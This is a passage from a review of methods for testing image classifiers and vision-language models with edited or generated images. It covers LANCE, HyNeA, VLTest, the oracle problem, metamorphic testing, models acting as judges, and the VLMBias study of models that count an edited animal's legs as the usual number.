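| Black | 87.4% | 485 ms |
| Object | 87.1% | 487 ms |
| Scene | 85.5% | 491 ms |

Covering part of the object lowered people's accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points, but the kind of covering made a difference of only about 2 points. A model that recognizes an object behind a grey patch but not behind a guitar is therefore using the context in a way that people mostly don't. A tester also shouldn't expect perfect accuracy on covered objects, since some of them are hard for people too.

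### Editing a photograph through its caption

Pasting can't easily turn a kitchen into a beach or a husky into a schnauzer, but an image generator can. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, control such edits by changing a written description of the photograph. Their program has five steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph, for example as a hockey puck on a wooden table.
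2. A language model changes one element of the caption, such as "wooden table" to "marble table". It can alter the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture, such as photograph or painting.
3. A filter rejects changes that involve the correct label. Replacing the hockey puck with a basketball, for instance, would change the right answer.
4. The image generator Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption.
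5. The model under test classifies both pictures, and the program compares the answers.

The language model is a version of LLaMA-7B that Prabhu and colleagues trained on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5.

The fourth step is the hardest, because changing one word in a caption can make an image generator produce a completely different picture. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the caption. LANCE first works backwards from the original photograph to find noise from which the generator reproduces it. It then runs the generator with the new caption, but reuses the attention maps from the original run. These maps record which parts of the picture relate to which words and to one another, so reusing them preserves the layout.

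Copying the maps for more steps keeps more of the original picture. A new background needs more freedom than a new colour, so the program tries several settings. It checks the results with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The check relies on the quantity

agreement = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| × |ΔT|)

where ΔI is the difference between the lists for the two pictures and ΔT is the difference between the lists for the two captions. The agreement is 1 if the picture changed in exactly the same direction as the caption, and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. The program discards pictures that fail the check.

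Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers often rely on the surroundings, starting with 50 photographs per class. As a control, they ran the photographs through the generator without changing the caption. They also tried a simpler alternative, replacing a random word in the caption.

| Model | Original photographs | Unchanged caption | Random word changed | LANCE |
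|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The control column shows that passing a photograph through the generator barely lowers accuracy. The edits themselves lowered it by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Part of this loss may be due to wrong labels. Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 edited pictures to 15 people, who found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If 5% of all the edited pictures have wrong labels and a model gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy falls by about 5% of its original value. This would account for ConvNeXt's entire loss of 4.3 points and 4.0 of the 5.9 points that ResNet-50 lost, but only 2.8 of the 8.0 points that CLIP lost. The evidence that LANCE found real weaknesses is therefore strongest for CLIP.

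Of the types of edit, changing the background altered the models' confidence in the correct class most, followed by changing the type of picture. But people also judged the label plausible least often after these two edits (93% for each, compared with 99% for adjective edits), and they rated background edits lowest for carrying out the requested change. These differences are uncertain, with ten pictures per type, but they suggest that the largest effects may partly reflect less reliable editing.

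Some edits also change more than the caption specifies. When the language model replaced "woman" with "lifeguard", the image generator made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Replacing "people" with "athletes" changed their apparent race. The filter also sometimes misses edits that make the original label wrong. One photograph was labeled "space bar", but the language model replaced the typewriter in its caption with a painting, which has no space bar. Duan and colleagues' VLTest runs automatic checks on its edited images to catch this kind of problem.

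The most useful results are specific to a class. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies, but not after LANCE changed the huskies to schnauzers. The model's confidence in "howler monkey" depended strongly on the colour of the background, and its confidence in "seat belt" on the type of vehicle. Prabhu and colleagues found such patterns by grouping similar word changes and looking for the groups with the largest effect on confidence.

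LANCE doesn't use the model's answers to choose the next edit, so its percentages, like those from 3DB, are not worst-case scores. A tester could add a search by generating more edits of the kind that just caused a failure.

### Searching inside an image generator

LANCE can make only changes that a caption can describe. An examiner can make many more kinds of change by using a generator's latent space, which is the set of number lists from which the generator makes pictures. Similar lists usually give similar pictures, so a small change to a list might make a face slightly rounder or move a shadow. The examiner can search these lists for pictures that a model gets wrong, even if no one has a word for the change.

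*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which starts with a generated picture instead of a photograph. A diffusion model produces, for example, a picture of a pizza, and HyNeA checks that the model under test recognises it. HyNeA then changes how the diffusion model generates the picture until the model under test gives a different answer.

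To do this, it makes a trainable copy of parts of the generator and leaves the original unchanged. The result of each affected layer becomes

z_new = F(z) + γ × G(z + c)

where z is the current state of the picture inside the generator, F is the original layer, G is the copy and c is a signal that the program computes from the answer of the model under test. The factor γ sets the strength of the copy's influence. It starts at zero, so the first picture comes out unaltered. Training then changes the weights of the copy to lower

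‖A − B‖ + log Σ_c exp(y_c) − y_t

Here A is the original photograph, B is the altered one, y_c is the model's raw score for class c, and t is the wrong class that the examiner wants the model to choose. The first term penalises changes to the pixels. The remaining terms get smaller as the model becomes more confident in t. The examiner tries to lower this loss, unlike the losses in earlier examples.

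HyNeA computes how each of the copy's weights affects this number by working backwards through the model under test and the whole generation process. This requires access to the internals of the model under test, so HyNeA can't test most commercial VLMs.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two programs that use only the model's outputs. Mimicry mixes the latent codes of two pictures, and GIFTbench recombines codes and adds noise to them. The table gives the results for three ImageNet classifiers, with a range where their results differed.

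| Program | Answer changed | Right answer unchanged, according to people | Images shown to the model per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 79% | 17–25 | 64–98 s |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 29% | 2,485–2,529 | 109–121 s |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46% | 282–700 | 190–213 s |

HyNeA needed about a hundredth as many images as Mimicry, because it used each image to work out how to change every weight, not just to measure how well the last change had worked. The time saving was much smaller, because working backwards through a diffusion model takes a lot of computation.

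The second column of figures matters more than the first, because an altered pizza that no longer looks like a pizza isn't a failure of the classifier. On these figures, about a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures and more than two thirds of Mimicry's are doubtful. The survey was small, with 20 valid responses and only fair agreement between people. It covered just two classes for GIFTbench and included no unaltered pictures, which would have shown how many of the doubtful cases come from the generator. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, so some people may have been unsure what the label meant.

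The survey covered only the ImageNet pictures, but HyNeA also changed every answer it targeted in tests with faces and road scenes. On faces, it tried to reverse a classifier's answer about an attribute such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". Weissl and colleagues report that the changes were mostly limited to the relevant part of the face. The same part would change if the person really stopped smiling, so the classifier may often have been right. Similarly, when a detector no longer reports a car in a road scene, the altered picture may not contain a recognisable car. Neither result is good evidence of a failure until people have checked the pictures.

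A success rate of 100% also doesn't show which classifier is more robust, because a search of this kind, given enough freedom, can probably make any current classifier fail, just as pixel perturbations can. The size of the change needed to cause a failure would be more informative. The changes are also unlabeled, so someone still has to look at the pictures and work out what caused the errors.

### Realism and variety

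Testers can make generated pictures more realistic by keeping them closer to the average of what the generator has learned. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied how this affects the failures that a search finds. Their method, called truncation, replaces each latent code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ × (w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average code and ψ lies between 0 and 1. With ψ = 1 nothing changes. With ψ = 0.6, a number that was 2.0 above the average ends up 1.2 above it.

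For each setting, they used a version of Mimicry to collect 25 pictures on which the classifier had changed its answer. Two people then judged whether each picture was still a valid example of its class. The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Variety is the average perceptual difference between the valid pictures, and effort is the number of starting codes per valid failure.

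| ψ | Digits: valid | Variety | Effort | Colour pictures: valid | Variety | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 46 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 | 29 | 16 of 25 | 0.400 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 23 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 | 26 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 | 7 |

Moderate truncation, which makes the pictures more realistic, produced more valid failures for less effort. However, the variety of failures fell by a fifth or more between the first row and the last. A tester who wants many confirmed failures quickly could therefore use a ψ of about 0.6, while one who wants to find as many kinds of failure as possible should also search with weaker truncation.

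With only 25 pictures per setting, chance could easily explain the differences in validity for the colour pictures. It is a less likely explanation for the improvement from 11 to 20 for the digits. All the pictures were tiny and the classifiers simple, so the best value of ψ may differ for larger photographs.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried a much simpler search, which lowers ψ step by step until the classifier changes its answer. On pictures of clothing, it found 25 valid failures from 93 starting codes. The searches that mixed codes at a fixed ψ needed between 392 and 718 starting codes to find 23 to 25. The simple search had no advantage on the colour pictures, but its success on clothing is a reason to try a simple search along a single direction before building a more complicated search.

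### Editing medical images

General-purpose image editors now let testers request an alteration in plain language. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used one such tool, the image generator and editor Nano Banana, to test two medical models.

Chest X-rays often carry letters and labels that show the side of the body or how staff took the picture. A model can learn to predict pneumonia from these markers if, for instance, one hospital uses a distinctive label and has many pneumonia patients. Peng and colleagues had the editor remove all the markers from 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 normal ones. Classifiers built on the chest X-ray model Eva-X had an AUC of 0.965 before the change and 0.967 after it, so they don't seem to depend on the markers. This negative result is useful because it rules out a specific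 suspicion, at least for this set of X-rays.

They then added a small calcified granuloma, a hardened spot that often remains after an old infection, to the normal X-rays only. The AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.957, and the average probability of "normal" for these X-rays fell from 0.754 to 0.721. The effect is statistically clear but small. It is also harder to interpret than the marker test, because a doctor might not call an X-ray with a granuloma entirely normal, even though a granuloma is not pneumonia. The editor may also have left traces in the normal X-rays that the pneumonia X-rays lacked. Using the editor to redraw the normal X-rays without adding anything, as Prabhu and colleagues did with their photographs, would help rule this out.

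Such traces can affect how well a classifier performs. When Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays that Nano Banana had generated, cropping out its watermark and the surplus area around the chest raised the AUC on one set of real X-rays from 0.643 to 0.792.

The other model, VisionFM, recognises 39 categories in photographs of the back of the eye. Added shadows hardly changed its AUC (0.994 to 0.992), but they lowered its area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, from 0.928 to 0.888.

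Peng and colleagues also added a tessellated pattern, in which the blood vessels behind the retina show through like a mosaic. They tested the pattern at two strengths for seven diseases. The table shows the average probability that VisionFM gave to the correct disease for four of the seven.

| Disease | Original | Mild pattern | Moderate pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central serous chorioretinopathy (fluid under the retina) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.822 |
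| Preretinal haemorrhage (bleeding in front of the retina) | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.857 |
| Retinal artery occlusion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Massive hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 0.870 | 0.859 | 0.857 |

The mild pattern had almost no effect on these diseases, but the moderate one clearly affected two of them, so testing at several strengths is worthwhile. An average probability of 0.822 is still high, however, and the model may have given the right answer for most of these pictures.

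An expert rated 95 of the edited eye photographs for clinical plausibility, and they averaged 4.2 out of 5. The patterns scored 4.6 and the shadows 3.9. A plausible picture doesn't necessarily show what the tester asked for. In a separate part of the study, Nano Banana generated pairs of neck ultrasound images for people with a higher and a lower body mass index. An expert also rated these images as plausible, at 4.0 on average, but correctly picked the heavier person in only 18 of 50 pairs. For an edited eye photograph, the more important question is whether the disease is still visible.

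### Recognising objects by their overall shape

A tester can deliberately remove information from a photograph, for example by filling in an object with black to leave only its silhouette. To judge a model's errors on such pictures, the tester needs to know how well people do on them.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared more than 200 neural networks with people in a study published in *iScience*. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became silhouettes, and others showed only a surface, such as fur, without an outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape. No network matched the human pattern of results across all these conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever the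 silhouette was the only clue.

In a further experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks failed. The networks' answers for cats and butterflies included "crossword puzzle" and "chain mail", which fit the crosses rather than the outlines (Deutschlandfunk, *Studie*, 2026). Leclerc and colleagues misled a classifier in much the same way by putting animal skins on rendered mugs and pitchers.

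*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, also from 2026, combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. Five of the best networks identified the object that supplied the outline in 35% of trials and the one that supplied the surface in 27%, while people identified the outline in 87%.

The researchers told people whether to name the shape or the surface, but gave the networks no such instruction. This difference can't explain the whole gap. Even if either answer counts as correct, the networks were right in only about 61% of trials, well below the human score for shape alone.

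People rely on rough outlines in fog, at dusk and when something blocks the view, so the weakness could matter for self-driving cars and robots. An examiner could search for it by keeping an object's outline and varying the pattern inside. In the study by Kato and colleagues, networks trained on both pictures and text came closer to human performance overall, but dpa-AFX reports that they too lost their advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

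## How can a tester know that the right answer has not changed?

A changed answer counts as a failure only if the right answer stayed the same. If an edit turns a red apple green and the model, asked for its colour, answers "green", that answer is correct. The tester therefore needs an oracle, a way to determine the right answer, for every altered image. Reliable oracles are often hard to get, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a situation where a program's expected output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain.

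Even if few alterations change the right answer, they can account for a large share of the apparent failures. Suppose an examiner alters 1,000 images, and 50 of the alterations change the right answer. A good model correctly changes its answer on all 50. If it wrongly changes its answer on 10% of the other 950, the tester sees 145 changed answers, of which 34% are not failures. If a better model wrongly changes its answer on only 2% of the 950, the tester sees 69 changed answers, of which 72% are not failures.

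These figures are invented, but *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) mentions an earlier study by the same researchers that found the same tendency. Pictures that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the model under test was good.

An adaptive search can make it more likely that the right answer changes, because it looks for alterations that raise the model's loss. The loss rises when the model gives less probability to the original class, which happens if the search finds a real weakness but also if it turns a lamp into a bowl.

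### Where false failures come from

An alteration can erase the object from a picture, leaving no correct answer. DeepXplore, one of five test programs that Riccio and Tonella examined, brightens or darkens pictures, and it turned some almost completely white or black.

An alteration can also turn the object into something else. Sinvad, another of the five, searches among the images that an image generator can produce. It started from a picture of the house number 5 and produced a clear picture that people read as a 1. A classifier that answers "1" is right, but the program records an error because the image is still labeled 5.

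Editing an image can make a question about it ambiguous. If an edit adds a second mug of another colour, "What colour is the mug?" no longer has a single answer. Rewording the text can also change the right answer. Duan and colleagues found that statements about pictures often depend on a number or a quantifier, such as "all" or "some", and that a paraphrase that changes this word can make a true statement false.

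An image editor sometimes fails to make the change the tester asked for. The old answer is then still correct, and a model that gives it would be marked wrong. For *PROGRESSLM*, the researchers wanted pictures that contradicted a step in a robot's task, so that the right response would be "not applicable". A vision-language model wrote an instruction, such as changing a red apple to green or replacing an egg with an orange, and an image editor applied it. People then checked whether each result contradicted the step and looked natural, and kept only 23.5% of the edited images. The rejected images include some that were edited correctly but looked unnatural, so the share with wrong labels would be lower than 76.5%.

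Editing can leave artefacts even where nobody asked for a change. Duan and colleagues compressed photographs with a neural network and rebuilt them without any other edit. This changed the right answer for 2–6% of the test items, because the rebuilt photographs could differ in colour, number of objects or written text.

A model may give the right answer in different words. When the reference answer is "sofa" and the model switches to "couch", a program that compares strings reports a failure.

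### How often test programs change the answer

Riccio and Tonella measured two of these problems with the help of 220 people. They ran five programs that generate test images on classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. The programs started from images of a 5 for the digit tasks and of a pizza for ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make their changes inside an image generator, and DeepJanus redraws digits from editable curves. Each program produced 100 images that the classifier got wrong for each digit task, and all except DeepJanus also produced 20 from pizza photographs.

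Two people judged each picture, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed. A picture was valid if people could assign it to one of the classes. The table shows the share of pictures that were valid and, among those, the share that people still assigned to the original class.

| Program | Digits: valid | Still "5" | House numbers: valid | Still "5" | Photographs: valid | Still "pizza" |
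|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

A valid image does not guarantee that the right answer is unchanged. The two judges agreed on 74 of Sinvad's house numbers and found 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed a 5. Counting every changed answer as a failure of the model would have credited Sinvad with finding 100 failures.

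On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. This figure probably understates how often the programs preserve the right answer. DLFuzz makes barely visible changes, yet people read half of its house numbers as something other than 5. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may well misread the originals too. Riccio and Tonella give no figure for unaltered house numbers, so we can't check this.

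### Rules about how answers should relate

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should relate. Darkening a photograph slightly shouldn't change what the model calls the object. Adding one apple to a bowl should raise the model's count by one. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing with these rules in 1998.

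*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes a relation in two parts,

Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ

where Rᵢ is a relation between inputs, such as "the second picture is a slightly darker copy of the first", and Rₒ is a relation between outputs, such as "the two answers are the same". A test reports a fault when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ doesn't.

*From Untestable to Testable* points out that once someone has written the rule, a program can apply it to millions of pictures without labels, which is useful where labels are scarce. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes MetaVLM, which searches for a small set of changes that makes CLIP and BLIP break such rules on underwater images. It exposed more wrong predictions than random search.

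A tester can also check outputs other than labels, such as a robot's path. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) checked whether a simulated robot's path changed when a change to the input should have affected it, and stayed the same when it shouldn't have. It applied five of these expected relations between input and path across five models and four tasks, and found several kinds of failure besides uncompleted tasks.

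Metamorphic relations have two weaknesses as oracles. They test consistency, so a model that answers "cat" to every picture passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. When two answers conflict, the relation doesn't show which is wrong. Testers can avoid both problems by starting only from images that the model labels correctly.

The other weakness is harder to avoid, because a relation is reliable only when its assumption about the alteration holds. The assumption that the answer stays the same holds for mild darkening but fails once the picture has turned black, so a person or a program still has to check each altered image.

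### How VLTest checks for a changed answer

VLTest, which Duan and colleagues published in October 2026, makes this check for every failure it reports. It tests vision-language models on three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches a photograph, whether a statement about two photographs is true, and answering questions about a photograph.

VLTest alters a photograph with a VQGAN, a network that compresses a picture into a 32 × 32 grid of codes and can turn the grid back into a picture. Each code comes from a list of 8,192 and describes how a small patch looks. VLTest replaces the 15 most frequent codes in the photograph, wherever they occur, with other codes from the list. The change is stronger when the new code is less similar to the old one.

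One language model writes five paraphrases of the text. Another replaces up to five words in each, without changing names or numbers. The program keeps the versions closest in meaning to the original.

Three filters then remove doubtful alterations before the model under test receives them:

- The new text must imply the original and the original must imply the new text, each with a probability of at least 0.80 according to a language model.
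- The similarity between the altered photograph and the starting one must be at least 0.90, as measured by an image encoder.
- For captions and true statements, the photograph and the text must still fit together about as well as before. For captions that don't match, they mustn't fit much better than before.

Without filters, 86.5% of the image changes and 78.8% of the text changes preserved the right answer. Among the changes that passed their filters, 95.4% of the image changes and 93.1% of the text changes did.

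Compressing and rebuilding a photograph can change a model's output even though the right answer stays the same. This happened for 4–9% of the test items that VLTest went on to use. VLTest therefore uses the rebuilt photograph as its seed, but only if the model answers correctly on it. The unchanged-caption control in LANCE serves the same purpose.

Each test of a combined change uses four inputs. One example shifted the shading of some donuts and reworded "What color are the donuts?" as "Which color do these donuts have?". The table shows the model's answers.

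| | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt photograph | brown | brown |
| Altered photograph | brown | yellow |

The model handled each change alone and failed only on the combination.

When the tested model's answer changes, another vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick, acts as the judge. It first receives the seed, the known correct answer and the altered input, and checks whether that answer still holds. It doesn't receive the tested model's output at this stage, so a plausible wrong answer can't influence it. In a separate call, it checks whether the output is correct. VLTest reports a failure only if the right answer is unchanged and the output is wrong. For a combined change, the judge must also confirm that the tested model answered correctly when each change was made alone.

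### What the judge rejected

In the main experiment, six fine-tuned models produced 148,314 changed answers that differed from the reference. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. In 14.8% of cases the right answer had changed, in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge abstained, and in 1.4% the model's answer was correct but worded differently. The confirmation rate was highest for changes to the photograph alone, at 86–92%, compared with 77–87% for text changes and 75–83% for combined changes.

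Graduate students then labelled a sample of the confirmed failures without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the verdicts, depending on the task and the kind of failure. If about 92% of the confirmed failures are real, about three quarters of all the changed answers were real failures. Among other mistakes, the judge missed changes in the right answer, marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, and wrongly attributed failures to a combined change.

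The judge rejected 22.5% of the 110,152 apparent failures on inputs that combined an image edit with a text edit. Checking the combined input accounted for 19.7 percentage points of this, and checking each edit separately added 2.8. In 8.3% of cases, each edit preserved the right answer on its own but the two together changed it. A tester who approves image edits and text edits separately would therefore get some wrong labels.

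Duan and colleagues sorted 180 of the confirmed combined failures by hand. More than half involved linking a property to the wrong object or misjudging how objects were arranged. Errors about numbers and quantifiers came mostly from the true-or-false statements.

VLTest also found 112 to 250 combined failures per 1,000 tests in four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger of two Qwen3-VL models had 20–29% fewer of these failures than the smaller one. These rates count every failing input, even when several inputs share the same failure mode.

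### Do the two changes interact?

A failure that needs both changes can happen in two ways. Each change may slightly lower the model's score for the right answer, and the two reductions together may be enough to cause an error. Or the two changes together may do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Duan and colleagues distinguish these cases with a margin η, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the wrong answer that the model gave on the combined input. A positive margin means that the model prefers the right answer. A margin of 4 means that it considers the right answer about 55 times as likely. If the two effects simply add up, the margin on the combined input should be

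predicted η = η(image changed) + η(text changed) − η(seed)

Suppose the seed has a margin of 4, the altered photograph alone has 1.5 and the reworded question alone has 2. The predicted margin for the combination is 1.5 + 2 − 4 = −0.5. Because this is negative, the model should fail on the combination, and a failure there is additive.

If the margins for the single changes are 2.5 and 3, the predicted margin for the combination is 2.5 + 3 − 4 = 1.5, so the model should still get it right. If it fails anyway, the failure comes from an interaction between the two changes.

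Of the 84,768 failures that Duan and colleagues could classify, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% were interactions. In the typical failure, the measured margin was slightly higher than predicted, so the two changes partly cancelled out. Most combined failures therefore seem to come from two moderate weaknesses, and a tester could look for them by recording how far each single change lowers the margin.

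However, the split depends on the scale. If the first example had only two possible answers, margins of 4, 1.5 and 2 would correspond to probabilities of 98%, 82% and 88% for the right answer. Adding the effects as probabilities predicts 82 + 88 − 98 = 72%, so the model should have been right, and the same failure would count as an interaction. The 16.5% is therefore a result about log-probabilities. The calculation also doesn't work for models that return only text.

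### Automatic validators

Programs that check generated pictures existed long before VLTest. Riccio and Tonella tried two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both compress a picture and rebuild it with a network trained on ordinary examples. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the input, the program rejects the input as unlike the training data.

The validators agreed with people on 78% of the pictures, but they judged surface features rather than whether a person could recognize the picture. They rejected most of the DeepXplore digits that people could read, apparently because the backgrounds weren't completely black. On ImageNet, they accepted every picture, including Sinvad pictures that people found meaningless, because those pictures consist of ordinary textures and edges.

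*DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) trained a validator on human judgements. The validator agreed with people on 98% of the digits, 86% of the house numbers and 96% of the photographs. GPT-5.1, given only a written definition of validity, reached 78%, 75% and 92%. On digits from DLFuzz, GPT-5.1 was right only 26% of the time, although people had found those digits easy to read.

The trained validator also needs few labels. With a tenth of the training pictures, the best version lost between 1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. It was less accurate on pictures from a test program missing from its training data, and when that program was Sinvad, its accuracy on Sinvad's photographs was only 77%.

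High accuracy is weaker evidence that a validator works when nearly every picture is valid. In Riccio and Tonella's original data, people accepted 64 of the 70 photographs on which they agreed, so a validator that accepted everything would score 91%. All the training pictures also started as images of the digit 5 or a pizza, so it is unclear how well the validator works for other classes.

A validator of this kind checks only whether an image belongs to some class, so it would correctly accept a 5 that has become a clear 1. This was the most common problem with Sinvad's house numbers, and a tester needs a separate check for it. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning to balance a validator's accuracy against the amount of labelling people must do.

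### How reliable are models as judges?

A vision-language model can check whether a picture is valid and whether its answer has changed, but it may overlook the change. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four such models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Their test set, FOCUS, contains over 4,000 altered outputs, most with a deliberate error. Some are answers about an image, such as one with "labrador" in place of "dalmatian". Others are pictures made from a description, such as one with shadows pointing towards the light. People reviewed every alteration and marked the harmless ones, such as paraphrases, which a judge shouldn't penalise.

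The judges worked in three ways. They scored one output on its own, compared the original with the altered version, or scored the altered version with the original as a reference. The table gives the range over all four models and the different instructions they received.

| Method | Answers: errors missed | Answers: harmless changes penalised | Pictures: errors missed | Pictures: harmless changes penalised |
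|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output alone | 25–48% | 50–74% | 32–56% | 32–60% |
| Comparison of two | 12–23% | 78–88% | 18–36% | 65–89% |
| Score with reference | 15–22% | 74–83% | 22–30% | 64–70% |

Having a judge compare two outputs is a doubtful oracle, although Khan and colleagues recommend it because the judges missed the fewest errors that way. With the simplest instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answer in 87% of cases with a real error, but also in 85% of cases with a harmless change, so it mostly detected that something was different, which the tester already knows.

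Other remedies didn't reliably help. Giving the models more time to reason improved some results and worsened others. The judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score, but reading the explanations caught only a few more errors. In pictures, the judges had the most trouble with violations of physics and common sense. For tasks that depend on fine visual detail or physical reasoning, Khan and colleagues advise adding human review or task-specific measures.

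These miss rates don't apply directly to VLTest, whose judge has the narrower task of checking whether one known answer still holds, rather than rating quality. People agreed with about nine in ten of the failures it confirmed. But it missed some changes to the right answer, and Duan and colleagues note that showing it the original answer may bias it towards finding no change.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model under test. If neither recognises a school bus lying on its side, the judge may reject the picture as invalid, and the tester misses a real failure. Duan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a judge from a different model family and an image filter that doesn't share an encoder with the tested models.

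### People, rules and models compared

| Oracle | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people for 1,080 pictures | Two people agreed on 93–99% of each program's digits, but on only 68–76% of its house numbers |
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing per picture once someone has written it | Before filtering, "the answer stays the same" was false for 13.5% of VLTest's image changes and 21.2% of its text changes |
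| Model as judge | Two calls per altered input in VLTest | People disagreed with 5–11% of the failures that VLTest confirmed |

People are the natural standard, but they can't check every altered image. At the rate in Riccio and Tonella's study, it would have required about 30,000 people to check the 148,314 changed answers in VLTest's main experiment. People also disagree about small or unclear pictures. Riccio and Tonella discarded those pictures, but doing so removes the borderline cases that a search tends to produce.

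Rules work best when the tester renders the whole scene, because the renderer already has the correct label. A rule can't detect when an edit to a photograph has gone wrong.

Most testers will need to combine methods. VLTest applies filters that need little computation to all alterations, sends the judge only the cases where the model's answer changed, and uses people to measure how often the judge is wrong. The number of cases people label limits how precisely the tester can estimate the number of real failures. For combined failures in the caption task, people agreed with the judge on 92.3% of 39 labelled cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%. Labelling 400 cases would narrow the uncertainty to about 3 percentage points either way.

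## What do altered images reveal about recent vision-language models?

Recent vision-language models often answer based on what a familiar object normally looks like instead of what the picture shows. Testers have found this by altering one detail, such as giving a dog a fifth leg, and then asking about it. Unlike most of the tests described so far, these deliberately change the right answer to a new one that the tester knows, so a model that still gives the old answer is wrong. Newer models do much better than those of 2025 on the best-known test of this kind, but many still fail on freshly made images.

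### Extra legs and extra stripes

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a test built from seven kinds of picture. Image generators added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals and extra stripes or circles to the logos of shoe and car brands. Computer programs drew the other pictures, such as flags with one star too many and chessboards with one piece missing. People reviewed the generated pictures and removed unclear ones, but the selection didn't depend on whether a model had failed.

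The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered test.

| Kind of picture | Right answers | Expected but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Brand logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
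| National flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with an extra or missing line | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusions are the exception because they need only a yes-or-no answer and half of them are unaltered. The models were right 24% of the time on the altered illusions.

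Most of the models' wrong answers were the number that is normally correct. If the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would vary more. The extra legs were also easy to see. People counted an altered animal's legs correctly 94% of the time after looking for two seconds, and 50% of the time after only a fifth of a second. The game boards are weaker evidence, since counting the lines on a Go board is tedious for people too.

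### Where the mistake arises

A model might miss the fifth leg because its image encoder loses the detail or because its language model doesn't use it. Vo and colleagues tested these explanations in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right on 95% of new pictures, while the full model was right on only 50% and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

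This suggests that the information reached the language model, which didn't use it. However, the classifier had thousands of training examples for this one task. It may also have partly learned to recognise traces of editing, because an image editor had added the fifth legs.

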